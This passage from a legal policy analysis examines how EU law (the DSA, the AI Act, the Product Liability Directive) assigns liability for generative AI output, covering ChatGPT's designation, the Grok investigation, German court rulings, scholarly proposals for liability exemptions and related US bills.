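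OpenAI has not publicly contested the result. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* quotes a spokesperson as saying that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA". The spokesperson accepted the label for the search function but did not address the rest of ChatGPT.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the Commission designated. In December 2025, a cross-party group of EU lawmakers had asked whether search and conversation were one service or two (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmakers quiz commission over ChatGPT designation under platform rulebook*). In its announcement, the Commission called ChatGPT "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". Three days later, Tobias Mast noted in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026) that the decision itself was still unpublished.

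Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, relies on a Politico report that the designation does not cover most conversations. For example, asking ChatGPT for the candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but discussing whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, interpret the designation more broadly. They note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions and suggest that the chat function could be a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess under Article 34.

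Recital 15 of the DSA supports the narrower view, since it applies the rules only to the provider's services that fall within their scope. But this limit would be very hard to enforce. ChatGPT can search the web without being asked, so a single conversation could move in and out of the DSA's scope several times without the user noticing.

### Why designation does not settle the exemption

Designation imposes duties but does not determine whether OpenAI is exempt from liability for a particular answer. Under Recital 29, a service is classified as a conduit, cache or host case by case, according to its technical functions. Under Recital 28, a search engine is exempt only to the extent that it fits one of those categories.

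Stan argues that designating ChatGPT as a platform would have shielded OpenAI from liability by implying that a model's output is third-party material. This overstates the designation's effect. Even a very large online platform is exempt only for what its users supply, and Recital 18 would still have excluded text from OpenAI's own model from the exemption. OpenAI could have cited the designation in court, but it probably would not have provided a defence.

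ChatGPT's search engine label gives OpenAI a weaker argument for a liability exemption. The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service and recognises only three kinds of intermediary service, so the Commission must think that ChatGPT performs at least one of those three functions for some information. OpenAI could cite this when it claims an exemption for stored queries or links, but it would help little with generated text.

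### Grok on X

A provider's legal position changes when its model is part of a platform, as Grok is on X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask the chatbot to alter photographs of real people, and some used it to undress children in those photographs. Citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Vergnolle (2026) says in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images were generated and spread on X.

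In January 2026 the Commission opened formal proceedings against X over whether it had assessed and mitigated the risks of Grok's features before introducing them in the EU. The Commission did not need to classify Grok first, because X was already a very large online platform and its duties extended to the features built into it. Bassini and Palumbo point out that this route lets the Commission reach X, but not necessarily Grok as a system.

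A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* said that ChatGPT resembled a search engine and that the conclusion would have been different if it had been part of a social network "as Grok is". ChatGPT became subject to the top-tier duties because it searches the web and has enough users. A standalone image generator with no web search and no public gallery would probably not be subject to them, however many people used it to make the same pictures.

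When a user uploads a Grok image to X in an ordinary post, X is hosting that user's content, so the liability exemption can apply. An exemption is hard to justify if Grok's own account publicly replies with the image, because the content then comes from a system belonging to X's corporate group. The Commission can leave this question open because X must meet its risk duties under the DSA whether or not it is exempt from liability for a particular image.

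The outcome was still undecided on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle called the investigation a "critical stress test" for the DSA. She worries that if the Commission cannot enforce the rules over child abuse images, it is unlikely to enforce them over more contested material.

### What courts have decided about AI output

Two German courts have held AI companies responsible for what their models produced. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim order against xAI, Grok's developer, at the request of the campaign group Campact. Grok's account on X had posted the false statement that Campact received taxpayers' money. The court attributed the statement to xAI because the company had adopted it by publishing it through Grok's account, and prohibited xAI from repeating it.

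The Munich Regional Court addressed liability in more detail on 11 November 2025 in GEMA v OpenAI. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, had sued because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the outputs. The court disagreed because OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the model, and the prompts were too simple to dictate the wording of the outputs. The judgment was open to appeal.

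Neither ruling interprets Article 6 of the DSA, and an interim order carries limited weight. Still, both courts asked who controlled the content and found that the company did. The Munich court's reasoning leaves some room for a different answer where the prompt determines more of the output, much as in the spelling example above.

The Munich court also held that the lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models were unlawful copies. If other courts agree, a model file could itself be illegal content. A site hosting the file would then have to remove it after a valid notice or lose its liability exemption for that file, even if no one had ever prompted the model to produce the lyrics.

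### Liability where no exemption applies

If an AI company has no exemption, claims against it for defamation, copyright infringement and most kinds of negligence depend largely on national law. In Germany, for example, a claimant can recover damages if the defendant broke a statute designed to protect people in the claimant's position.

The Commission tried to make such claims easier in 2022 with a proposed AI Liability Directive. The directive would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output, including where the fault was a breach of certain AI Act duties. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It did so later that year.

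The new Product Liability Directive, which did become law, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, meaning the injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. When a company builds its product on someone else's model, the model's developer can also be liable if a defect in the model made the product defective.

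Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of data, with exclusions for professional use. Campact and GEMA could not have claimed, and neither could a person whose only loss was a damaged reputation.

Product liability is difficult to apply to bad advice, even when the advice causes an injury. In 2021 the CJEU considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive likewise does not treat information as a product. An AI company could rely on this if its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. The claimant would answer that the defect lies in the software that produces such advice. This seems the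 better argument, because a chatbot's function is to produce answers.

Frontier developers may also have a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states can restrict this defence. Where it remains available, it could be fiercely disputed because even developers do not fully understand how their models behave.

### When breaking a safety rule helps the claimant

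Proving a defect in a large model would be expensive, but the directive gives claimants some help. Under Article 10, a court must presume that a product is defective if the product fails to meet mandatory safety requirements intended to protect against the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce. The company can rebut the presumption in either case.

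A manufacturer that breaks a relevant safety rule faces the regulator and also starts the civil case at a disadvantage. Under the DSA's independent design, by contrast, a breach does not affect the liability exemption. The link between breach and liability is still looser than in a conditional design, because the breach affects only what the claimant has to prove, and the company can still win.

It is unsettled whether the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models count as safety requirements of this kind. The Act's rules for high-risk systems fit the category well, since many of them prescribe properties of the product, such as accuracy and robustness, while Articles 53 and 55 mostly regulate what the provider does. A missing copyright policy or training summary is unrelated to the risk of injury. The Article 55 duties to mitigate systemic risks and to protect the model against cyberattack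 are the most likely to qualify.

If a provider skipped its mitigation work and a criminal then used the model to disable a hospital's systems, injuring a patient, the patient's lawyer could argue that Article 55 exists partly to protect public health and safety. The provider would reply that Article 55 concerns large-scale risks to the EU, not each individual's safety, and that the presumption applies only when the product itself fails to comply, not when the company's procedures do. The provider's argument is closer to the wording of the presumption. Breaking the Code of Practice would be even weaker evidence because the Code is not a mandatory requirement.

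A breach could still matter without the presumption. Article 7 of the directive requires courts to consider relevant safety requirements when deciding whether a product is defective, along with any recall or similar intervention by an authority. If the claimant has a plausible case, Article 9 lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the risk assessments and test results that Article 55 requires it to produce.

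## Proposals to combine an exemption with duties for AI providers

AI providers in the EU have duties, but probably no liability exemption for what their models write. Several legal scholars want to change this, and some would give providers both a liability exemption and due diligence duties, as in the DSA. They mostly focus on harms such as defamation, disinformation and copyright infringement, and few of them consider frontier models specifically.

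### The stick-and-carrot proposal

Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo argued on Verfassungsblog in April 2026 for combining a liability exemption with duties for AI providers. They call this a "stick-and-carrot" approach, with the DSA's risk duties as the stick and its lighter liability for illegal content as the carrot. The EU could apply the DSA itself to generative AI or write a separate regime modelled on it.

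The proposals' first premise is that the AI Act's systemic-risk duties apply to models, while many dangers depend on the finished product. To keep a chatbot from encouraging users to harm themselves, the model's developer can test how the model responds to prompts about suicide and restrict its answers. But the company running the chatbot also has to decide what warnings users see, when to interrupt a conversation and when to contact emergency services.

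The second premise is that the DSA's duties could fill this gap, because they apply to a whole service. Bassini and Palumbo think it would be paradoxical if X had to assess Grok's risks while the provider of a standalone chatbot with the same faults had no such duty.

They fear that without an exemption, providers could face strict liability for content "generated by a black box". They conclude that the law should make the risk duties binding "in exchange for a more favorable liability regime". They add that this would help Europe compete and would particularly benefit small and medium-sized companies below the DSA's top tier.

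The point about smaller companies fits badly with the rest of the argument, because these companies would receive the exemption without the heaviest duties that a provider like OpenAI would take on in return.

### Narrower proposals

*Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (Hacker, Engel and Mauer, 2023), written before the AI Act was final, argued that risk rules should focus on applications. It compared models to screws, which have to meet aerospace standards only if they go into a spaceship. It proposed extending the DSA's notice-and-action system and its trusted flaggers (approved bodies whose notices take priority) to large generative models. The largest developers would also need risk management and audits.

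Under Hacker and colleagues' plan, flaggers would experiment with prompts and search the internet for ways around a chatbot's safeguards. They would send the company the prompt and the output. Engineers would then have to change the system so that the prompt no longer produced that output, and try to block easy workarounds. Hacker and colleagues do not propose a liability exemption in return. They favour joint liability for developers and the companies that deploy their models, up to the point where each loses influence over the model.

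In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2025) also prefers the DSA's duties to the AI Act's. Abiri sees chatbots as successors to search engines and social media, and so favours a law that scales duties to a service's reach and requires audits of its moderation. Abiri accepts that the DSA probably does not cover generative AI, and proposes no exemption.

Botero Arcila's *Is it a Platform?* (2023) examines EU liability for harmful or false information from language models. A passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's 2023 item of the same title recommends addressing many of these risks "at the outset, with current content moderation law". Bassini and Palumbo cite Botero Arcila as a source for their stick-and-carrot approach.

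In *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs*, Feng proposes using German tort law to achieve something close to an exemption. For infringements of copyright and personality rights, which include reputation, a chatbot's provider would normally be liable only if it failed to act after a notice or ignored obvious illegality. Its voluntary checks would not count against it. Companies that only supply models to businesses, or release them openly, would generally not have to act even after a notice, because their customers have more control over how people use the model.

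Feng would impose stricter duties on riskier products. In a case in Hangzhou, China, an image platform let users train and share small add-ons for its model. One add-on made the model consistently draw the Japanese character Ultraman, which the base model could not do from the name alone. The court thought this made infringement easier to identify and prevent, so the platform could be liable even without notice of infringement.

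Lin and Guan (2025), in *From safe harbours to AI harbours*, propose making immunity from copyright claims over AI output depend on separate duties for data suppliers, model developers and deployers. A data supplier, for example, would have to disclose where its material came from. The proposal builds on section 512 of the DMCA, and they suggest that the EU could fit such a scheme into the DSA and the AI Act.

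By contrast, Tech Policy Press' *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms* would combine the DSA's duties with more liability. It proposes that the EU treat generative AI models as very large online search engines (VLOSEs) and revive the AI Liability Directive, at least for chatbots.

| Proposal | Duties | Liability |
|---|---|---|
| Bassini and Palumbo | The DSA's risk duties, or similar ones | An exemption like a host's |
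| Hacker and colleagues | Notice-and-action and trusted flaggers; audits for the largest developers | No exemption |
| Botero Arcila | Existing content moderation law | Cited by Bassini and Palumbo in support of an exemption |
| Abiri | DSA duties in preference to the AI Act's | No exemption proposed |
| Feng | Duties of care in tort law | Mainly after a notice; relief for companies that only supply models |
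| Lin and Guan | Different duties for each role | Copyright immunity for those who comply |
| Tech Policy Press | VLOSE duties | More liability |

### Whether the reasons for the exemption still apply

The liability exemptions were meant for companies that handled other people's speech, a role that Ershad Tavanadoost (2026) describes in *Reconceptualizing Information Society Services (ISS) in the Era of Generative AI* as "technical, automatic, and passive". A chatbot provider does not fit this description. The thesis proposes a new legal category, "Enhanced Generative Intermediaries", for services that both pass on information and create it. This category would make such services easier to classify, but lawmakers would still have to decide whether to exempt them from liability.

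Bassini and Palumbo accept that the DSA's liability exemptions fit AI providers poorly. Their better argument is that nobody edits the AI system's answers. Feng similarly treats the provider as having failed to prevent an infringement, since the system produced the content.

AI providers have control over their models' answers even though no editor reviews each answer. They choose the training data, adjust the model's behaviour and decide which filters to apply, and these choices affect millions of answers at once. A social network has much less influence over what its users write.

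Exempting AI providers could also leave some victims with nobody to sue. A person harmed by a false post on an exempt platform can at least try to sue whoever posted it. But if a chatbot produces a false claim in response to an innocent question, the user has done nothing wrong and the provider would be exempt. Bassini and Palumbo do not address this problem.

### Private output and irreversible harm

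A victim can often find an illegal post on a platform and ask the company to remove it. But AI output goes directly to the user, as Lin and Guan point out, so a person may never find out that a chatbot has told a stranger something false about them.

The trusted flaggers in the 2023 proposal would partly solve this, because they would actively look for harmful output. They could find a trick that defeats a chatbot's safeguards for everyone, but they would be much less likely to find an invented accusation against one private individual unless that person asked them to look.

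Even after receiving a notice, the provider may struggle to fix the problem. Feng notes that a filter that compares output with training data can catch copied text but not false statements of fact. A user may also be able to get around the filter with a single instruction.

Removal often comes too late. Hacker and colleagues warned that even strict enforcement of the DSA "cannot undo the harm done" by false or hateful content already in circulation. They therefore wanted companies to moderate content when it is generated as well as when it spreads. When a single answer does all the harm, a notice system cannot help the first victim, but a risk assessment might if the company does it before launch and acts on the results.

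### Whether strict liability is the alternative

Bassini and Palumbo overstate the liability providers face for false or infringing text when they present the exemption as a way to avoid strict liability. Strict product liability does not cover harm to reputation or copyright infringement, and German tort law generally requires fault for damages.

Their fear has more basis in German cases about orders to stop publishing something. In one case Feng discusses, a portal's automated software had published false information about a company. The Kiel Regional Court held the operator directly responsible whether or not it knew of the error, although the decision was open to appeal. Feng considers this too strict and prefers the approach Germany's Federal Court of Justice took to autocomplete suggestions, which required the search engine to investigate only once it learned of a violation.

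A negligence rule would fall between exemption and strict liability, because a company would owe damages only if it had failed to take reasonable care. The difficulty of understanding how a model works does not clearly favour the provider, which may not fully understand its model but can at least test it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, recommends strict liability for general-purpose AI partly because claimants and courts know much less about these systems than providers do.

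A good argument for some limit on liability is Abiri's warning that strict rules could make companies remove lawful content and make AI systems less useful. A provider that had to pay for every false statement might stop its chatbot from discussing living people. A negligence rule would reduce this danger while still letting some victims recover damages.

### The case for putting liability first

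An exemption leaves victims to bear more of the losses from a chatbot's errors. A regulator can fine the company, but the fine does not compensate the person harmed. Botero Arcila later argued in *AI liability in Europe* that liability must complement risk regulation for this reason, and because regulation alone may not give everyone enough incentive to take care.

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) goes further and proposes making liability the main way of regulating AI. A company that expects to be held liable for unlawful output has a reason to find out what went into its model and how to retrain it. The proposal would divide liability between developers and deployers according to whether a harm originates in the model or has an outside cause. Both would have to help correct unlawful output, and a company could avoid liability only if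 it disclosed its inputs.

This proposal is also an exchange, but it starts from liability and offers relief from it in return for transparency. It suits defamation and copyright better than disinformation, where the harm may be spread over a whole electorate and nobody has an obvious claim. Lawsuits also come after the harm, and many victims cannot afford them. These limits are good reasons to keep the DSA's risk duties, but they do not show that providers also need an exemption.

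### Whether the DSA contains an exchange

Bassini and Palumbo's phrase "in exchange for" misdescribes the DSA. The Act's liability exemptions do not depend on its due diligence duties, so a provider that breaches the duties can keep its exemption. Companies also did not obtain the exemptions by accepting the duties, since the exemptions are more than twenty years older than most of the duties.

The phrase makes more sense as a description of political bargaining. Bassini and Palumbo say that lighter liability could offset the burden of the risk duties, and lawmakers might find it easier to pass the two together. Abiri reports a related argument that section 230, the American immunity for online services, is like a broadcasting licence, a public benefit that should carry public obligations.

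That argument is weaker for AI providers in the EU, because the EU has already imposed duties on them without giving them the benefit. The AI Act regulates their models, and ChatGPT's designation brings the DSA's top-tier duties with no promise of an exemption for its answers. Bassini and Palumbo could still argue that combining duties with an exemption would be fairer to providers, but the EU can make the duties binding without one.

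### A chatbot that defames a teacher

Suppose a company adds a chatbot feature that writes profiles of named people. The law requires a risk assessment before launch, but the company skips it. An employer asks about a teacher who has applied for a job, and the chatbot invents a conviction for assault. The teacher doesn't get the job and learns why a month later.

The outcomes below would apply if any new exemption worked like the DSA's hosting exemption and the company did not know about the false statement.

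| Rule | The teacher's claim for the lost job | The skipped assessment | If the company had done the assessment properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Can proceed under national law, which may require proof of fault | The regulator can fine the company; a court may treat the omission as evidence of carelessness | The claim can proceed, but fault is harder to prove |
| Independent design | The exemption blocks a claim based on the false statement itself | The regulator can fine the company; the teacher can claim for damage the omission caused | The exemption blocks the claim |
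| Conditional design | Can proceed under national law, because the company has lost the exemption | The regulator can fine the company, and the exemption no longer applies | The exemption blocks the claim |

Under the independent design, the teacher's remaining claim would be difficult because the teacher would have to show that a proper assessment would have led the company to prevent this particular error. The exemption would not stop a court from ordering the company to block the accusation, and the company could become liable if it ignored a notice and the chatbot repeated the accusation.

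The conditional design gives the teacher the same chance of compensation as having no exemption, but the claim could still fail. As Feng notes, the AI Act's duties are only a limited guide to the care that tort law requires, so breaking one would not prove negligence by itself.

The conditional design is better for the teacher but harsher on the company, which could lose its exemption for other errors that no assessment would have caught. A narrower rule could remove the exemption only where the breach contributed to the harm. Under either design, someone defamed by a more careful company's chatbot would have no claim for the first false answer, although their loss would be just as great.

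### A catastrophe enabled by a frontier model

Suppose a provider skips the risk assessment the AI Act requires, and a criminal uses its frontier model to make a biological weapon that kills thousands of people. In one respect, this is closer than the teacher's case to the situation the exemptions were originally designed for, because another person committed the main wrong, but that person could never pay for the damage.

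A notice system would be almost useless here, because the provider might not learn of the misuse until the outbreak. An exemption that lasted until the provider knew would protect it during the only period when it could have prevented the deaths.

Without an exemption, victims could sue for negligence or rely on product liability, but they would have to prove that the model made a difference. Their losses might also exceed the company's assets, and liability beyond that amount would neither compensate them nor give the company more reason to take care. This makes duties before release more important than in the defamation case. It is a poor argument for an exemption, because the company already can't lose more than it owns.

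If an exemption covered these claims, the independent design would let the Commission fine the provider but leave victims little to claim for beyond damage caused by the skipped assessment. The conditional design would let the victims sue. But if the provider had instead produced a superficial assessment, the result would depend on whether a court or regulator could tell that it was inadequate.

An exemption modelled on the DSA might not cover such a case. It would protect the provider from liability for illegal information, but the victims would probably complain that the provider had released a dangerous product without adequate safeguards. Feng's relief for companies that only supply models would also be hard to justify here, because it depends on customers being better able to foresee and control misuse. A customer may know much less than the developer about whether a model can help make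 a weapon.

Two US bills offer AI developers a liability shield in return for disclosure, and one covers catastrophes. The federal *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, would protect developers from claims over AI errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products for clients. Developers would have to publish technical information and the instructions that guide the product's behaviour. They would lose the protection if they were reckless, or if a failure to update these documents on time caused the harm. The American Institute of Physics lists no action on the bill since its introduction in June 2025. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, or SB 3444, would shield frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", such as a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, unless they acted intentionally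 or recklessly. They would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release and publish a transparency report. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, on codes of practice, although these commitments bring no exemption in the EU. Cutinello, reporting for The Daily Line, describes the bill as an OpenAI initiative. In April 2026, Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quoted Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who gave it a slim chance of passing. The bill returned to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, the last action in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) record.
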